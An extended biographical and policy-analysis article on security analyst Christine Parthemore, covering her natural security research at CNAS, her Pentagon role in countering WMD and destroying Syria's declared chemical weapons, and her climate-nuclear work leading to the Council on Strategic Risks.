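# Christine Parthemore: career from the Center for a New American Security to the Pentagon and the Council on Strategic Risks

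## Education, research for Bob Woodward and the natural security program at CNAS

Christine Parthemore is an American security analyst who has worked on natural resources, climate change and weapons of mass destruction (WMD). She started out as an assistant to the journalist Bob Woodward. In 2007 she joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a new Washington think tank on defense and foreign policy, and she stayed until September 2011. She then moved to the Pentagon, where she worked on countering WMD. She spent 2016 in Tokyo on a fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations. She sat on the founding board of the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR), a nonprofit security policy institute that opened in 2017, and was its chief executive from 2020 until Mallory Stewart succeeded her in January 2026.

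A think tank is a research organization that tries to shape policy from outside government. Its staff write reports, brief officials, talk to reporters and testify before Congress. In Washington, many people also work at think tanks while they wait for a government job or after they leave one. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in February 2007. In 2009 almost all of its staff, including its leaders, left for the new Obama administration, as a colleague recalled in CNAS's *In Praise of ... John Nagl* (2012). Parthemore was one of the few who stayed, but she joined the administration two years later.

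### Education and work for Woodward

Parthemore earned a bachelor's degree from Ohio State University and a master's from Georgetown University's Security Studies Program. According to the Middle East Institute (MEI), her field at Georgetown was unconventional threats and nonproliferation, the effort to keep more states and groups from acquiring WMD. Her later work on weapons was therefore in the field she had studied. Her thesis project, however, became the basis for a report on minerals that she published at CNAS in 2011.

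Before CNAS, Parthemore was an assistant to Woodward, the *Washington Post* reporter who, with Carl Bernstein, uncovered much of the Watergate scandal. According to her World Politics Review biography, she worked on two of his books, *The Secret Man* (2005), about his Watergate source, Deep Throat, and *State of Denial* (2006), his third book on George W. Bush's wars.

In *Hasta Luego* (2011), her farewell post on the CNAS blog, Parthemore wrote that she was talking to Campbell and Flournoy about a job before their think tank officially existed. She was there from its first day. Some of her early work was editing, and Nagl (2007), then an Army lieutenant colonel and later the president of CNAS, thanked her for it in a paper that June. For a time she was the only woman researcher. In 2008 she co-wrote a chapter of *Climatic Cataclysm*, a book on what climate change means for foreign policy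 and national security.

### What natural security means

In June 2009 a paper from CNAS (2009) set out a program of study on what the think tank called natural security. The program would examine how the world's use of natural resources, and the resulting damage, affects the security of the United States. It covered energy, minerals, water and land, along with two consequences of consuming them, climate change and biodiversity loss. These were to be studied together because solving one problem can cause another. For example, a country that replaces oil with batteries and wind turbines depends less on oil exporters but more on suppliers of lithium and rare earths.

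Sharon Burke, who had worked at the State Department and the Pentagon, led the program first. She told the Senate in July 2009 that climate change was "directly a military problem", because it would alter the conditions in which forces operate. Parthemore later took over as director and also ran the program's blog.

Dependence on a resource can become a military problem in two ways. One involves equipment. When an air force buys a jet whose engine needs a particular metal, it commits to needing that metal for decades. If only a few countries sell the metal, one of them can stop exporting it because of a dispute or because its own factories need it. The price then rises and deliveries slip, so the jet costs more or arrives late. The supplier may not have to stop exports at all, since a credible threat to do so gives it leverage in unrelated negotiations.

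In *Sustaining Security*, Parthemore and Rogers (2010) described the other route, through other countries' land and water. Upland forest soil holds rain and releases it through the year. Once the forest is gone, nearby rivers fill with silt and may eventually run dry. People who lived by farming or fishing lose their income and move, often to places already short of water or land. Where a government already shuts some groups out of decisions, this pressure can feed civil conflict, which sends refugees across borders and draws in foreign forces. In Somalia, one of their cases, the government could not stop illegal fishing, which contributed to the piracy that brought an international military response to the Gulf of Aden.

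Parthemore and Rogers cited a United Nations analysis that found at least 11 violent conflicts since 1990 in which the loss of renewable resources played some part. They also wrote that the path from scarcity to conflict is far from inevitable, and that it is hard to know exactly what role resource loss plays. These caveats deserve emphasis because their cases are places already in trouble. A fair test of whether resource loss causes conflict would also count the countries that lost forests and fisheries and stayed at peace.

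Parthemore and Rogers advised analysts studying a current or likely war zone to ask whether conservation could soon remove a cause of fighting. Afghanistan was the obvious candidate because half its GDP came from farming and ranching and 75 percent of its land was at risk of turning to desert. Elsewhere, they advised analysts to look at whole regions and at how food, water, forests, energy and climate affect each other. They also wanted a natural security index, a published measure of where the risks were greatest. They thought much of this work should fall to the State, Interior and Agriculture departments, and did not assume that any of it was the military's job.

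### Petroleum and the 2040 goal

Three months later, Parthemore turned from renewable resources, such as fish and forests, to petroleum. In *Fueling the Future Force*, Parthemore and Nagl (2010) argued that the Department of Defense should make sure it can operate all of its systems on non-petroleum fuels by 2040.

Petroleum met up to 77 percent of the Defense Department's energy needs, and the ships and aircraft it was buying in 2010 would serve for decades. In Armed Forces Journal's *A post-petroleum era* (2010), the two authors doubted that oil would stay affordable, or even reliably available, for that long. GENI quoted their estimate that every dollar increase in the price of oil cost the department another $130 million. If that means a dollar a barrel over a year, the department was buying about 130 million barrels annually, and a $50 increase would cost it another $6.5 billion a year.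 The pair's 12 guiding principles relied on new technology, a wider mix of fuels and greater efficiency.

Karbuz (2010), a blogger on military oil use, called the recommendation a good start but the reasoning "not convincing". Parthemore's own figures show one weakness in the reasoning. In an interview reported in Federal News Network's *DoD prepares for post-petroleum era* (2010), she said that the Defense Department accounted for 2 percent of American petroleum use.

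In the same interview she called the dependence "a huge vulnerability". But a buyer that small, with that much money and a government behind it, would be among the last to lose its supply. CNAS also pointed to attacks on wartime fuel supplies, but a convoy carrying biofuel is as easy to attack as one carrying diesel, so only using less fuel reduces that risk.

In a reply, CNAS (2012) argued that the military should hedge with "drop-in" fuels, which work in existing engines, because some analysts expected access to oil to become severely constrained by 2050. I think this is a good argument for having alternatives but a weaker one for giving up petroleum.

 

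Parthemore and Nagl called only for the Defense Department to be able to operate without oil, which is consistent with the hedge. Federal News Network went further than they did when it summarized the goal as a "petroleum-free" department by 2040. Will Rogers, who ran the program after Parthemore, wrote in CNAS's *Signing Off* (2013) that the Pentagon was by then investing in alternative fuels so that its forces could run on a variety of energy sources.

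### Rare earths

In *Elements of Security*, Parthemore (2011) applied similar thinking to five minerals and one group of minerals, the rare earths, that defense manufacturers need. Washington was worried about the rare earths, which include neodymium, samarium and dysprosium. Some of them stay magnetic at extreme temperatures, which makes them hard to replace in jet engines and guided weapons. They are not rare, but they occur in such low concentrations that separating them takes long and exact processing.

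In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a skirmish in the East China Sea, and Japanese companies then reported that rare earth shipments from China had stalled for weeks. The Chinese government denied any formal embargo, but prices rose steeply. Donald Manzullo, the Illinois Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific, said the price of cerium rose from about $5 to $67 a kilogram.

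Parthemore thought the danger in relying on China for rare earths was short-term disruption and political pressure, not importing itself or running out, as many in Washington had concluded. The United States imported its whole supply of at least 17 commodities, mostly without any political consequence, and the U.S. Geological Survey expected the world's rare earths to last more than 100 years. She expected other producers to appear eventually, since China held only about half of known reserves. But China accounted for about 95 percent of output and had supplied an average of 92 percent of American rare earths since 2006, so it could cut off deliveries in the meantime. A new mine takes years and a lot of capital, and until one opened, American buyers had no good substitute, no economical way to recycle most rare earths and no government stockpile.

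She warned against blanket protectionism. She recommended that the Pentagon reexamine its supply chains, require contractors to disclose weak points in theirs, update its stockpiles and include mineral embargoes in its war games. She also recommended that Congress protect the government's ability to collect data on minerals.

The other minerals are a useful check on the argument. These are Parthemore's figures:

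| Mineral | Main source of US supply | Main holder of known reserves | Disruption, 2005–2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare earths | China, 92% | China, about half | Yes |
| Rhenium | Chile, 93% of metal powder | Chile, about 52% | Yes |
| Niobium | Brazil, 84% | Brazil, 80–90% | No |
| Lithium | Chile, about 59% | Chile, about 58% | No |
| Gallium | Germany, about 26% | No estimate | No |
| Tantalum | Australia and China, 17% | Australia and Brazil | No |

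Niobium supply looks about as vulnerable as rare earth supply, but it was not disrupted. Unlike with rare earths, the government appeared to hold a stockpile of niobium, and the seller was Brazil. Two disruptions among six cases are too few to show which warning signs predict trouble, and Parthemore noted that rhenium and rare earths differed on most of the economic factors she had listed.

The economist Roderick Eggert made a calmer case in "Critical Minerals and Emerging Technologies," published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He argued that mineral scares had come and gone since the Second World War, and that governments and companies could manage the risks if they learned from earlier scares. Parthemore agreed that the problem was manageable but worried about complacency between scares.

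She testified before Manzullo's subcommittee on September 21, 2011. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' transcript, *China's Monopoly on Rare Earths* (2011), shows that she was the only one of the four witnesses from outside industry. She called the concentration of supply among a few suppliers the most glaring warning sign, which is a stronger claim than the niobium case supports. When a member asked how much the military spent on rare earths, she answered that no one knew, including the Pentagon. Another asked which laws Congress should repeal to get American mines going, and she could name none. She also mistakenly believed that a Pennsylvania company made neodymium magnets. Robert Strahs, a magnet manufacturer, told the hearing that nobody in the country did.

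Representative Bill Johnson asked Parthemore how likely China was to do to the United States what it had done to Japan. She said it depended on the circumstances, but that any country with that much control would "100 percent" use it when the moment suited, and that the United States would do the same. Mark Smith, the head of the mining company Molycorp, was more hopeful. He told the subcommittee that his company's mine at Mountain Pass, California, had put the United States on track for a high degree of independence in rare earth production before the end of 2012.

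Parthemore's forecast has held up better. China restricted rare earth exports during its 2025 tariff dispute with the United States. That July, Representative Young Kim said China processed 92 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Fox Business' *China's 'chokehold' over critical minerals has created 'life or death matter'*.

### Teaching and departure from CNAS

From 2010 Parthemore also taught at Johns Hopkins University as an adjunct professor. Her courses were on energy and environmental security and on climate change and national security, and almost all of her students were mid-career security professionals. Biographies differ on when she stopped teaching there. Global Governance Forum's *Christine Parthemore* gives 2012, which is almost certainly too early. Belfer Center's *Christine L. Parthemore* dates from after her year in Tokyo and still lists the post. In January 2020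 CSR announced her appointment in Center for Climate & Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks* and described her as nearing a decade of teaching at Johns Hopkins.

By the time Parthemore left CNAS on September 30, 2011, her view of how resource pressures threaten security had changed. Analysts had expected these pressures to show up mainly as migration and unrest in fragile states, the main concern of *Sustaining Security*. In her farewell post for CNAS, she wrote that the hardest problems had turned out to lie between major powers, in the South China Sea and the Arctic. A wave of countries was also about to take up civilian nuclear power for the first time, and she feared that no one had fully worked out how this would affect the spread of nuclear weapons. She started at the Pentagon the next week.

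## Countering weapons of mass destruction at the Pentagon

Parthemore joined the Defense Department in early October 2011 and had left by July 2015. That month, *Arms Control Today* published Andrew Weber and Parthemore's *Innovation in Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015). Its author note lists her new affiliations as Johns Hopkins and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Her biographies don't include the date she left or her title on arrival. They list only one Pentagon post, senior advisor to the assistant secretary in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological (NCB) defense programs. Weber was the assistant secretary until October 2014, when he moved to the State Department to help coordinate the response to Ebola. Parthemore may have left when he did or stayed on for some months.

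### The NCB office and its senior advisor

Weber's office, known as the NCB office, handled much of the technical side of defense against WMD. According to the Center for Climate & Security, it managed more than $3 billion a year in research and development, acquisition, treaty compliance and international partnerships. The work ranged from developing vaccines for American troops to helping another country secure its collection of dangerous germs.

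The U.S. House of Representatives (2013) published a list of the office's components that includes Chemical and Biological Defense, which dealt with protective equipment and medicines, and Nuclear Matters, which dealt with the upkeep and safety of nuclear weapons. The list also includes the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a much larger organization with its own director, which carried out many of the programs.

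The office also had a role in the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Defense and Energy Departments agree on what the nuclear stockpile needs. The Defense Department deploys the weapons, and the Energy Department builds and maintains them. An under secretary of defense chaired the council and the assistant secretary ran its staff, so the Center for Climate & Security overstates the office's role when it credits the office with "directing" the council.

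A senior advisor to an assistant secretary has influence but little formal authority. She can draft options for her boss, speak for him in meetings and run a project from day to day, but she cannot commit the department's money on her own or settle American policy. On a matter as large as Syria, even the assistant secretary could only make recommendations, and the Secretary of Defense and the president made the decisions. Parthemore's Belfer Center biography reflects these limits, saying that she "advised and assisted in managing" the $3 billion and managed major projects on the Asia-Pacific and the Middle East.

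Other parts of the Pentagon also worked on countering WMD. In testimony to Congress, the head of Global Strategic Affairs, a policy office, named the NCB office as one of four bodies that shared this work (U.S. Department of Defense, 2011). This shared responsibility matters when assigning credit for what happened in Syria.

### Destroying Syria's declared chemical weapons

In late 2012, as civil war spread across Syria, Pentagon officials asked their scientists and engineers how any country could destroy the chemicals held by Bashar al-Assad's government if the chance arose. Most destruction plants are large, expensive and built for one place. Nobody wanted to build one in the middle of a war, and Weber and Parthemore thought that legal, political and logistical obstacles would probably have kept Syria's chemicals out of existing plants. No country had portable equipment that could destroy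 large amounts of liquid quickly.

In January 2013 the Defense Department formally told its experts to develop what became the Field Deployable Hydrolysis System. Hydrolysis means breaking a chemical apart with water. Operators pump the chemical agent into a reactor with hot water, in some cases adding a strong base such as sodium hydroxide. In mustard agent, the water replaces the chlorine atoms that make the molecule damage skin and lungs. The resulting liquid is still hazardous waste, but a commercial incinerator can burn it without being damaged.

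The engineers used chemistry they already knew and parts they could buy or find in the Pentagon's inventory. Within six months, they had the first unit in a tent at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Its pumps, tanks and hoses fit into two shipping containers, with several more containers for jobs such as heating the water. A crew could assemble it within 10 days. Each unit cost a few million dollars, and the department asked for seven before it knew where it would use them. One idea was to send a few to the region in case Assad lost territory and small batches of chemicals became available to destroy.

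On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. (Weber and Parthemore's article misdates the attack to August 13.) The United States threatened air strikes, and on September 14 it agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, the same day. On September 27, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty from The Hague, and the UN Security Council approved the legal basis for the removal.

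Parthemore has written that she and Weber briefed the OPCW's leadership in 2013 on American options for removing and destroying the chemicals. Defense officials then spent several weeks in The Hague explaining the technology to the organization's experts, and a small team later made the case to defense officials in other countries.

Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, including mustard agent and the ingredients of two nerve agents, sarin and VX. The chemicals were mostly stored as liquid in barrels and tanks and not yet loaded into weapons. The most dangerous 600 tons needed hydrolysis before incineration. The United States hoped to do this on land, but in November 2013 Albania refused to host the work. The Pentagon therefore put two hydrolysis units aboard the *Cape Ray*, an American cargo ship.

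Danish and Norwegian ships began to collect the chemicals from the Syrian port of Latakia in January 2014 and took away the last of them on June 23. On July 2, in the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, crews moved the 600 tons onto the *Cape Ray*. Specialists then neutralized about 581 tons of a sarin ingredient and 20 tons of mustard agent at sea in the Mediterranean, finishing in mid-August. Plants in Finland and Germany disposed of the waste. Commercial and government plants in several countries destroyed the rest of the declared chemicals, finishing in January 2016.

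### Who deserves the credit

The NCB office helped bring about the hydrolysis system and promote it to other governments. Weber and Parthemore credited the department's engineers, chemists and managers with the machine itself. The OPCW and the United Nations ran the removal mission jointly, and several countries supplied ships, escorts and destruction plants. On the Pentagon's policy side, Rebecca Hersman was deputy assistant secretary for countering WMD from 2009, and HuffPost describes her as a key leader on eliminating Syria's chemical weapons.

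Sources credit Parthemore personally with a narrower role. According to her Belfer Center biography, she managed a multi-year effort "contributing to" the international mission. The Center for Climate & Security's version describes the effort as "leading to" the mission, which suggests that the planning brought it about. The Belfer wording is fairer, because the mission came out of a diplomatic deal after the Ghouta attack. The planning was still a considerable contribution because it gave the United States something to offer when the deal was made. A machine ordered in September 2013 would probably not have been ready in time.

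Weber and Parthemore went further, arguing that the system allowed Washington to convince the world that moving the chemicals out of Syria was feasible. They had helped make that case, so they were well placed to know, but they also had a stake in the claim. The argument is strongest for the 600 tons that went to the *Cape Ray*, because no country had agreed to take them, and weaker for the other 700 tons, which went to existing plants.

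### The weapons Syria did not declare

The mission could destroy only what Assad's government admitted to having, which was not everything. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026), its inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and the chemicals removed in 2014 had also been destroyed. But after more than 12 years, the inspectors still could not accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. They had raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved only seven. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others.

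Syrian forces also kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW found that they did so in Douma in 2018, and its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Weber and Parthemore called the Pentagon's contribution "a textbook example" of rapid innovation and were careful to write about the declared stockpile, but they did not mention the doubts about the declaration that inspectors were already pursuing in 2015. The Pentagon's contribution was a faster way to destroy chemicals, which could not help inspectors find any that Syria had hidden.

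Inspectors got much better access after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts and received 37 boxes of documents. Samples from buried, decaying barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site already reported to the inspectors, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In May, a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets resembled those used in Ghouta.

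In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights. It also approved plans to destroy part of the newly declared stock at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, including materials for making a nerve agent (Newsday, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Al-Monitor (2026) put these in a category that covers unfilled munitions, so destroying them removed the means of delivering an agent but not the agent itself. By then Syria had also declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

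The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the treaty's members on November 24 that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Ibrahim (2026) also reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that a team had found more suspected equipment earlier that month. Dallafior and the Syrian government agreed to speed up the work, but nobody yet knows how much remains.

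### The American stockpile

The United States was still destroying its own chemical weapons while the Pentagon planned for Syria's. Congress had ordered the destruction of the US stockpile, which once exceeded 30,000 tons, in 1986. According to the author note in Green, Moulton and Parthemore's *Fulfilling the Humane Promise of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), Parthemore "helped oversee" the destruction program.

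Nearly 90 percent of U.S. chemical weapons had been destroyed by January 2012, an Army official recalled in a U.S. Department of Defense (2023) briefing. Parthemore had then been at the Pentagon for about three months. The remaining weapons were at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, where the main destruction plants did not start work until 2016 and 2019, after she had left. Oversight during her time there therefore mostly concerned building and preparing those plants. The Army, its contractors and a dedicated Pentagon program did the work on site.

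Workers at Blue Grass destroyed the last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, on July 7, 2023. It was also the last weapon in any stockpile declared by a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Rozei (2023) noted in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* that Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the treaty.

Syria's chemicals were in one respect easier to destroy than the American stockpile. Many American chemical weapons were loaded munitions, so workers had to handle explosives and propellant as well as the agent, often in shells and rockets stored for decades. Syria's chemicals were mostly bulk liquids, which a crew could pump straight into a reactor. A machine that costs a few million dollars cannot by itself do what the Pueblo and Blue Grass plants did, and it would be of limited use against another country's filled rockets.

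### Biosecurity partnerships

Parthemore also worked on programs to help other countries deal with biological threats. The Center for Climate & Security says her work included biosecurity capacity-building, global health security and preparation for emergencies of every kind. Such programs typically help a country secure the germs in its laboratories, train the people who handle them and detect outbreaks early. A defense department funds this work, which resembles public health, because the same laboratory can detect a natural epidemic or an attack.

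Her biographies do not name the countries or the results. The 2015 article gives examples of the department's work but does not credit her with a role in them. One is Able Response, a series of bioterrorism exercises with South Korea that helped the Pentagon develop disease-tracking systems. Another is the response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Army and Navy sent mobile laboratories to Liberia, and the wait for a diagnosis in key areas fell from 5–7 days to 3–5 hours. People who did not have Ebola could then leave the treatment units sooner, with less risk of catching it from patients there.

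The tracking systems were less useful. Weber and Parthemore wrote that bureaucratic hurdles had made it hard to share them with West African governments and aid groups. They blamed a lack of innovation, but by their own account the Pentagon already had the software. It lacked a quick way to give that software to people outside the U.S. government.

### The lessons she drew

Parthemore and Weber concluded from Syria and Ebola that governments put too much effort into inventing new tools and too little into finding new uses for old ones. A WMD threat can grow in weeks or months, while a research program takes years. They thought speed got too little attention, but they did not want to abandon treaties, export controls or long-term research.

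They suggested that governments could track nuclear, biological and chemical materials in real time, as companies already track their stock. The Pentagon was adapting "smart freezers" that record each time someone opens them and adds or removes a sample. Ordinary people could help detect violations, as Syrians did when they posted phone videos of the Ghouta attack. They also proposed prize competitions, which the Defense Department had used in robotics and energy. Cheaper tools would let poorer countries contribute to the work. American programs often left these countries with equipment they could not afford to maintain.

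Two cases are too few to support a general rule, and in the Syrian one, the engineers could adapt known chemistry in six months only because the United States had spent decades and billions of dollars destroying its own weapons. Once that program ended, its experts would retire or move on to other work. Parthemore later addressed part of this problem by recommending a standing body to preserve the technical skill needed to eliminate WMD, along with international planning for future missions.

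Eight years after the article with Weber, Parthemore returned to the subject on the legal website *Lawfare*, with more attention to treaties. Green and colleagues treated the end of the American stockpile as evidence that the Chemical Weapons Convention works, and gave much of the credit to the OPCW, with its independent staff and network of laboratories. They pointed out that the treaty could also adapt. After Russia used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the treaty's members added four Novichok agents to the list of controlled chemicals. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organization and no strong means of verification. This weakness is relevant to Parthemore's later case for making biological weapons ineffective.

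The State Department had found Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria in violation of the chemical weapons treaty, and Russia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok two months after the new listings took effect. Green and colleagues nonetheless judged that compliance had "for the most part, held". That is true by number of countries, since 188 of the 192 members were not on the State Department's list. But the treaty exists to stop the few governments that want these weapons, and inspectors could not reach many of the hidden sites in Syria until its government fell. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none had done so when the three authors wrote.

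## From a fellowship in Tokyo to the founding of the Council on Strategic Risks, 2016–2019

During her 2016 fellowship in Tokyo, Parthemore studied Japan's nuclear exports and its civilian nuclear cooperation with other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, began the fellowship in 1997 for mid-career Americans, according to Sparrow's *International Affairs Fellowship in Japan* (2015). Hitachi, which builds nuclear reactors, sponsors the fellowship.

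### Japan's nuclear exports

A country that sells a reactor often supplies fuel, training and maintenance for decades, so it can insist on conditions such as strict accounting for nuclear material or a promise that the buyer will not make its own fuel. When the United States dominated the market, it used this leverage to spread its own rules on safety and security, as *Exporting Nuclear Norms* (2020) explains. By 2016 Russia was winning many of the contracts and China wanted a share. Washington valued Japan as an exporter that might keep stricter standards in the market.

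The Fukushima accident of 2011 had led Japan to shut down almost all its reactors, but the government kept looking for reactor customers abroad. Agreements with India and Turkey brought economic benefits and closer relations, according to The Diplomat (2017), which expected Japan to keep exporting despite the risks to its reputation and to global security. But the exports made little progress. Vietnam had already canceled a planned Japanese-built plant in November 2016, and Hitachi suspended its project in Wales in January 2019.

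Parthemore's short paper *The Climate-Nuclear-Security Nexus* (May 2016) appears to be the closest thing to a published result of the fellowship. She signed it as executive director of the Center for Climate & Security, a Washington think tank, and did not present it as fellowship research. That September, the center also published a report on sea level rise and the American military from an expert panel she chaired. After Tokyo, her Belfer Center biography listed her as the founder of a consultancy, CLP Global.

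In the May paper, Parthemore argued that buyers were signing broader deals with suppliers that tracked nuclear material less strictly and had less money for verification. American policy was still based on the assumption that the United States would be a leading seller. She thought it would matter a great deal for Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia whether their reactors came from Russia or from a country such as Japan or France.

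That worry is reasonable, but a Russian contract could be the safer one in one respect. Hill and Holgate (2017), in *Nuclear Energy, Climate Change and Security Threats*, explained that America's competitors were offering lower prices, state financing and help with spent fuel. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so a supplier that takes it back closes off one route to a bomb. The United States had no such offer to make.

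### The climate and nuclear project

The Center for Climate & Security had started a project on these questions in 2016, with Parthemore as its director. She and Janne Nolan, a nuclear policy scholar at George Washington University, chaired its Working Group on Climate, Nuclear, and Security Affairs. About two dozen people first met in May 2017 at Airlie, a conference center in Virginia. They included retired generals and admirals, journalists, Parthemore's former boss Andrew Weber, the chief executive of a nuclear fuel company, and a program officer from the MacArthur Foundation, which paid for the project.

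The group's first report, Parthemore and Nolan's *A Framework for Understanding and Managing the Intersection of Climate Change* (2017), summarized the members' discussions and did not test their ideas against new data. Some steps in the report's argument are much stronger than others. The group deliberately included people who disagreed about nuclear power, and it took no position on whether the world should build more of it.

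Climate policy gives governments a reason to want reactors. Ten countries named nuclear power in the plans they submitted for the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Parthemore counted 13 countries that were taking steps to start or expand nuclear programs and eight more that were exploring the idea. China planned to build six to eight reactors a year through 2020 but did not keep up that pace. Climate was seldom the only motive. Jordan, for example, also wanted power to desalinate seawater.

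Climate change then makes the reactors harder to run. Most of them draw cooling water from a river, a lake or the sea. When that water is warmer, it cools less well and the plant produces less electricity. Regulators also limit how hot the water can be when the plant returns it. Hill and Holgate cited a plant in Waterford, Connecticut, that had to shut down in 2012, and French regulators' decision to let plants exceed the limits in 2003. These problems arise in hot weather, when people most need electricity for air conditioning. Plants on coasts and rivers also face worse floods.

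In an interview published in the Center for Climate & Security's *Christine Parthemore on Climate One* (2020), Parthemore said that the nuclear industry was generally not ready for climate change. Reactors run for decades, so she wanted planners to prepare for the climate expected during a reactor's lifetime as well as for today's risks. She cited Fukushima, where she said Japan had planned aggressively but the tsunami was worse than its standards allowed for. Japan's parliamentary inquiry was much harsher, concluding in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the operator and the regulators had known about the tsunami risk and failed to act. On that account, better forecasts would not have been enough unless someone also made the company act on them.

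A reactor also needs a working government to pay guards, inspect equipment and respond to emergencies. Drought, epidemics and large movements of people put demands on the same government. The working group worried about Bangladesh, where Russia was helping to build reactors while the country dealt with rising seas and terrorism. It also worried about Nigeria, which was considering nuclear power while it faced drought and the armed group Boko Haram. Militants in Nigeria had blown up energy infrastructure before.

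Nuclear power is linked to nuclear weapons mainly through fuel. An ordinary power reactor uses uranium enriched to a few percent, which cannot make a bomb. But a country with its own enrichment plant can enrich uranium further, and one that reprocesses spent fuel can extract plutonium. Specialists call the resulting ability to build a weapon quickly "latency." A country with this ability may not intend to use it, but its neighbors have to consider what a later government might do. India's Paris plan mentioned fast breeder reactors, which produce plutonium, and Pakistani media treated the expansion as a threat.

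In 2016 Parthemore was worried about Saudi Arabia because it had left nuclear energy out of its Paris plan and linked its nuclear ambitions to the Iran deal. In 2020 she said that neighbors might suspect countries of "climate washing" their nuclear programs, or using Paris commitments to make the programs look innocent. If a climate plan arouses suspicion whether or not it mentions nuclear power, it is little help in identifying suspicious programs. Enrichment, reprocessing and access for inspectors are better evidence, and Parthemore and Nolan did give these a good deal of weight in their report.

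### The disputed link to nuclear war

The working group's most serious claim was that climate change could make nuclear war more likely. Some members had a general sense that a hotter world would have more conflicts that could escalate. Parthemore and Nolan acknowledged that the causal mechanisms were not well understood and members disagreed about how likely nuclear war was. A follow-up paper, summarized in CNAS's *Stability at Stake* (2018), went further, saying there were "no linear, predictable pathways" to catastrophe in either field.

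South Asia was the main case. Hill and Holgate cited a 2011 editorial in a Pakistani newspaper which warned that a war with India over water would be nuclear. An editorial is poor evidence that a drought would lead a government to carry out such a threat. India and Pakistan kept to their 1960 water treaty through several wars. India suspended it in April 2025 in response to a terrorist attack in Kashmir, and the two countries fought the next month. The water dispute did not start the violence, and neither side used nuclear weapons.

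Hill and Holgate also wrote that drought had contributed to the flow of refugees from Syria. Other researchers dispute how much the drought contributed to the war, and point to the government's farm policies and repression. The working group chose its cases much as *Sustaining Security* had, without comparing them with countries that stayed at peace.

The group answered that security planners cannot wait for proof. Its report quoted Gordon Sullivan, a retired Army general, as saying that soldiers never have complete certainty and that waiting for it gets people hurt. This argument is a good reason to take cheap precautions, but it does not make any particular forecast more likely to be right, and it would justify preparing for almost any danger that experts can imagine.

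### What the project recommended

Most of the recommendations would be worth following even if the link to war is weak. In her 2016 paper, Parthemore called for steady funding for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs and advises on their safety. She also wanted analysts to find out what drives protests against reactors, since the protesters may be angry about water or unemployment. The 2017 report recommended developing realistic scenarios and war games about particular regions, and explaining the risks more clearly to politicians and the public.

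A second report, the Center for Climate & Security's *Amidst Growing Nuclear and Climate Threats*, followed in 2018. In it, Nolan said the United States should raise climate change and nuclear safety in its regular talks with China and India. Parthemore thought artificial intelligence would help officials see how the risks combined, but she emphasized war games more. The Planetary Security Initiative's *How climate change reinforces nuclear threats* describes more specific proposals, under which governments would combine climate, nuclear and security data in a single risk assessment and run stress tests to see how they would cope with a disaster near a reactor. The UN's framework for reducing disaster risk would also cover nuclear sites explicitly.

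Parthemore, Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell then made the case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that November. They argued, according to PreventionWeb's *The global responsibility to prepare for intersecting climate and nuclear risks*, that governments have a duty to prepare because new technology gives them unprecedented foresight. This reasoning works well for flood maps but less well for politics, where nobody has comparable foresight, and the group's argument about war depends on politics.

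### The founding of CSR

In 2017 Femia and Werrell, who ran the Center for Climate & Security, founded the Council on Strategic Risks as its parent organization. The center kept its name and became the council's first institute. The council could address dangers other than climate change, including the weapons issues Parthemore had worked on at the Pentagon.

Some descriptions of Parthemore also call her a co-founder, but that title belongs to Femia and Werrell. CSR's announcement of her appointment as chief executive, on the website of the Center for Climate & Security, called them the co-founders and Parthemore a founding board member. Her staff biography on the same website also says "founding Board Member." A founding board member oversees an organization from the start but did not necessarily think of it or set it up. Parthemore was closer to the work than many board members are, since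 she was already running one of the center's main projects.

Some of CSR's early money came from the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity. The MacArthur Foundation's *Council on Strategic Risks* lists three grants between 2018 and 2021, totaling $998,592. One funded further work by the climate and nuclear working group, which the foundation had previously supported through another charity, the Sustainable Markets Foundation. Another paid for CSR's experts to travel to The Hague to discuss nuclear-armed cruise missiles. The third supported work on American leadership in nuclear energy security. The amounts reported for 2018 are $380,000 and $18,592, which leaves exactly $600,000 for the remaining grant. The smallest grant presumably paid for the trip.

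### The Nolan Center and nuclear-armed cruise missiles

Nolan died in June 2019. She had worked at the State Department and in the Senate, and had written about how American officials make nuclear policy, notably in *Guardians of the Arsenal* (1989). CSR, which also had a climate institute, named its institute on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons. Parthemore was the center's director by January 2020.

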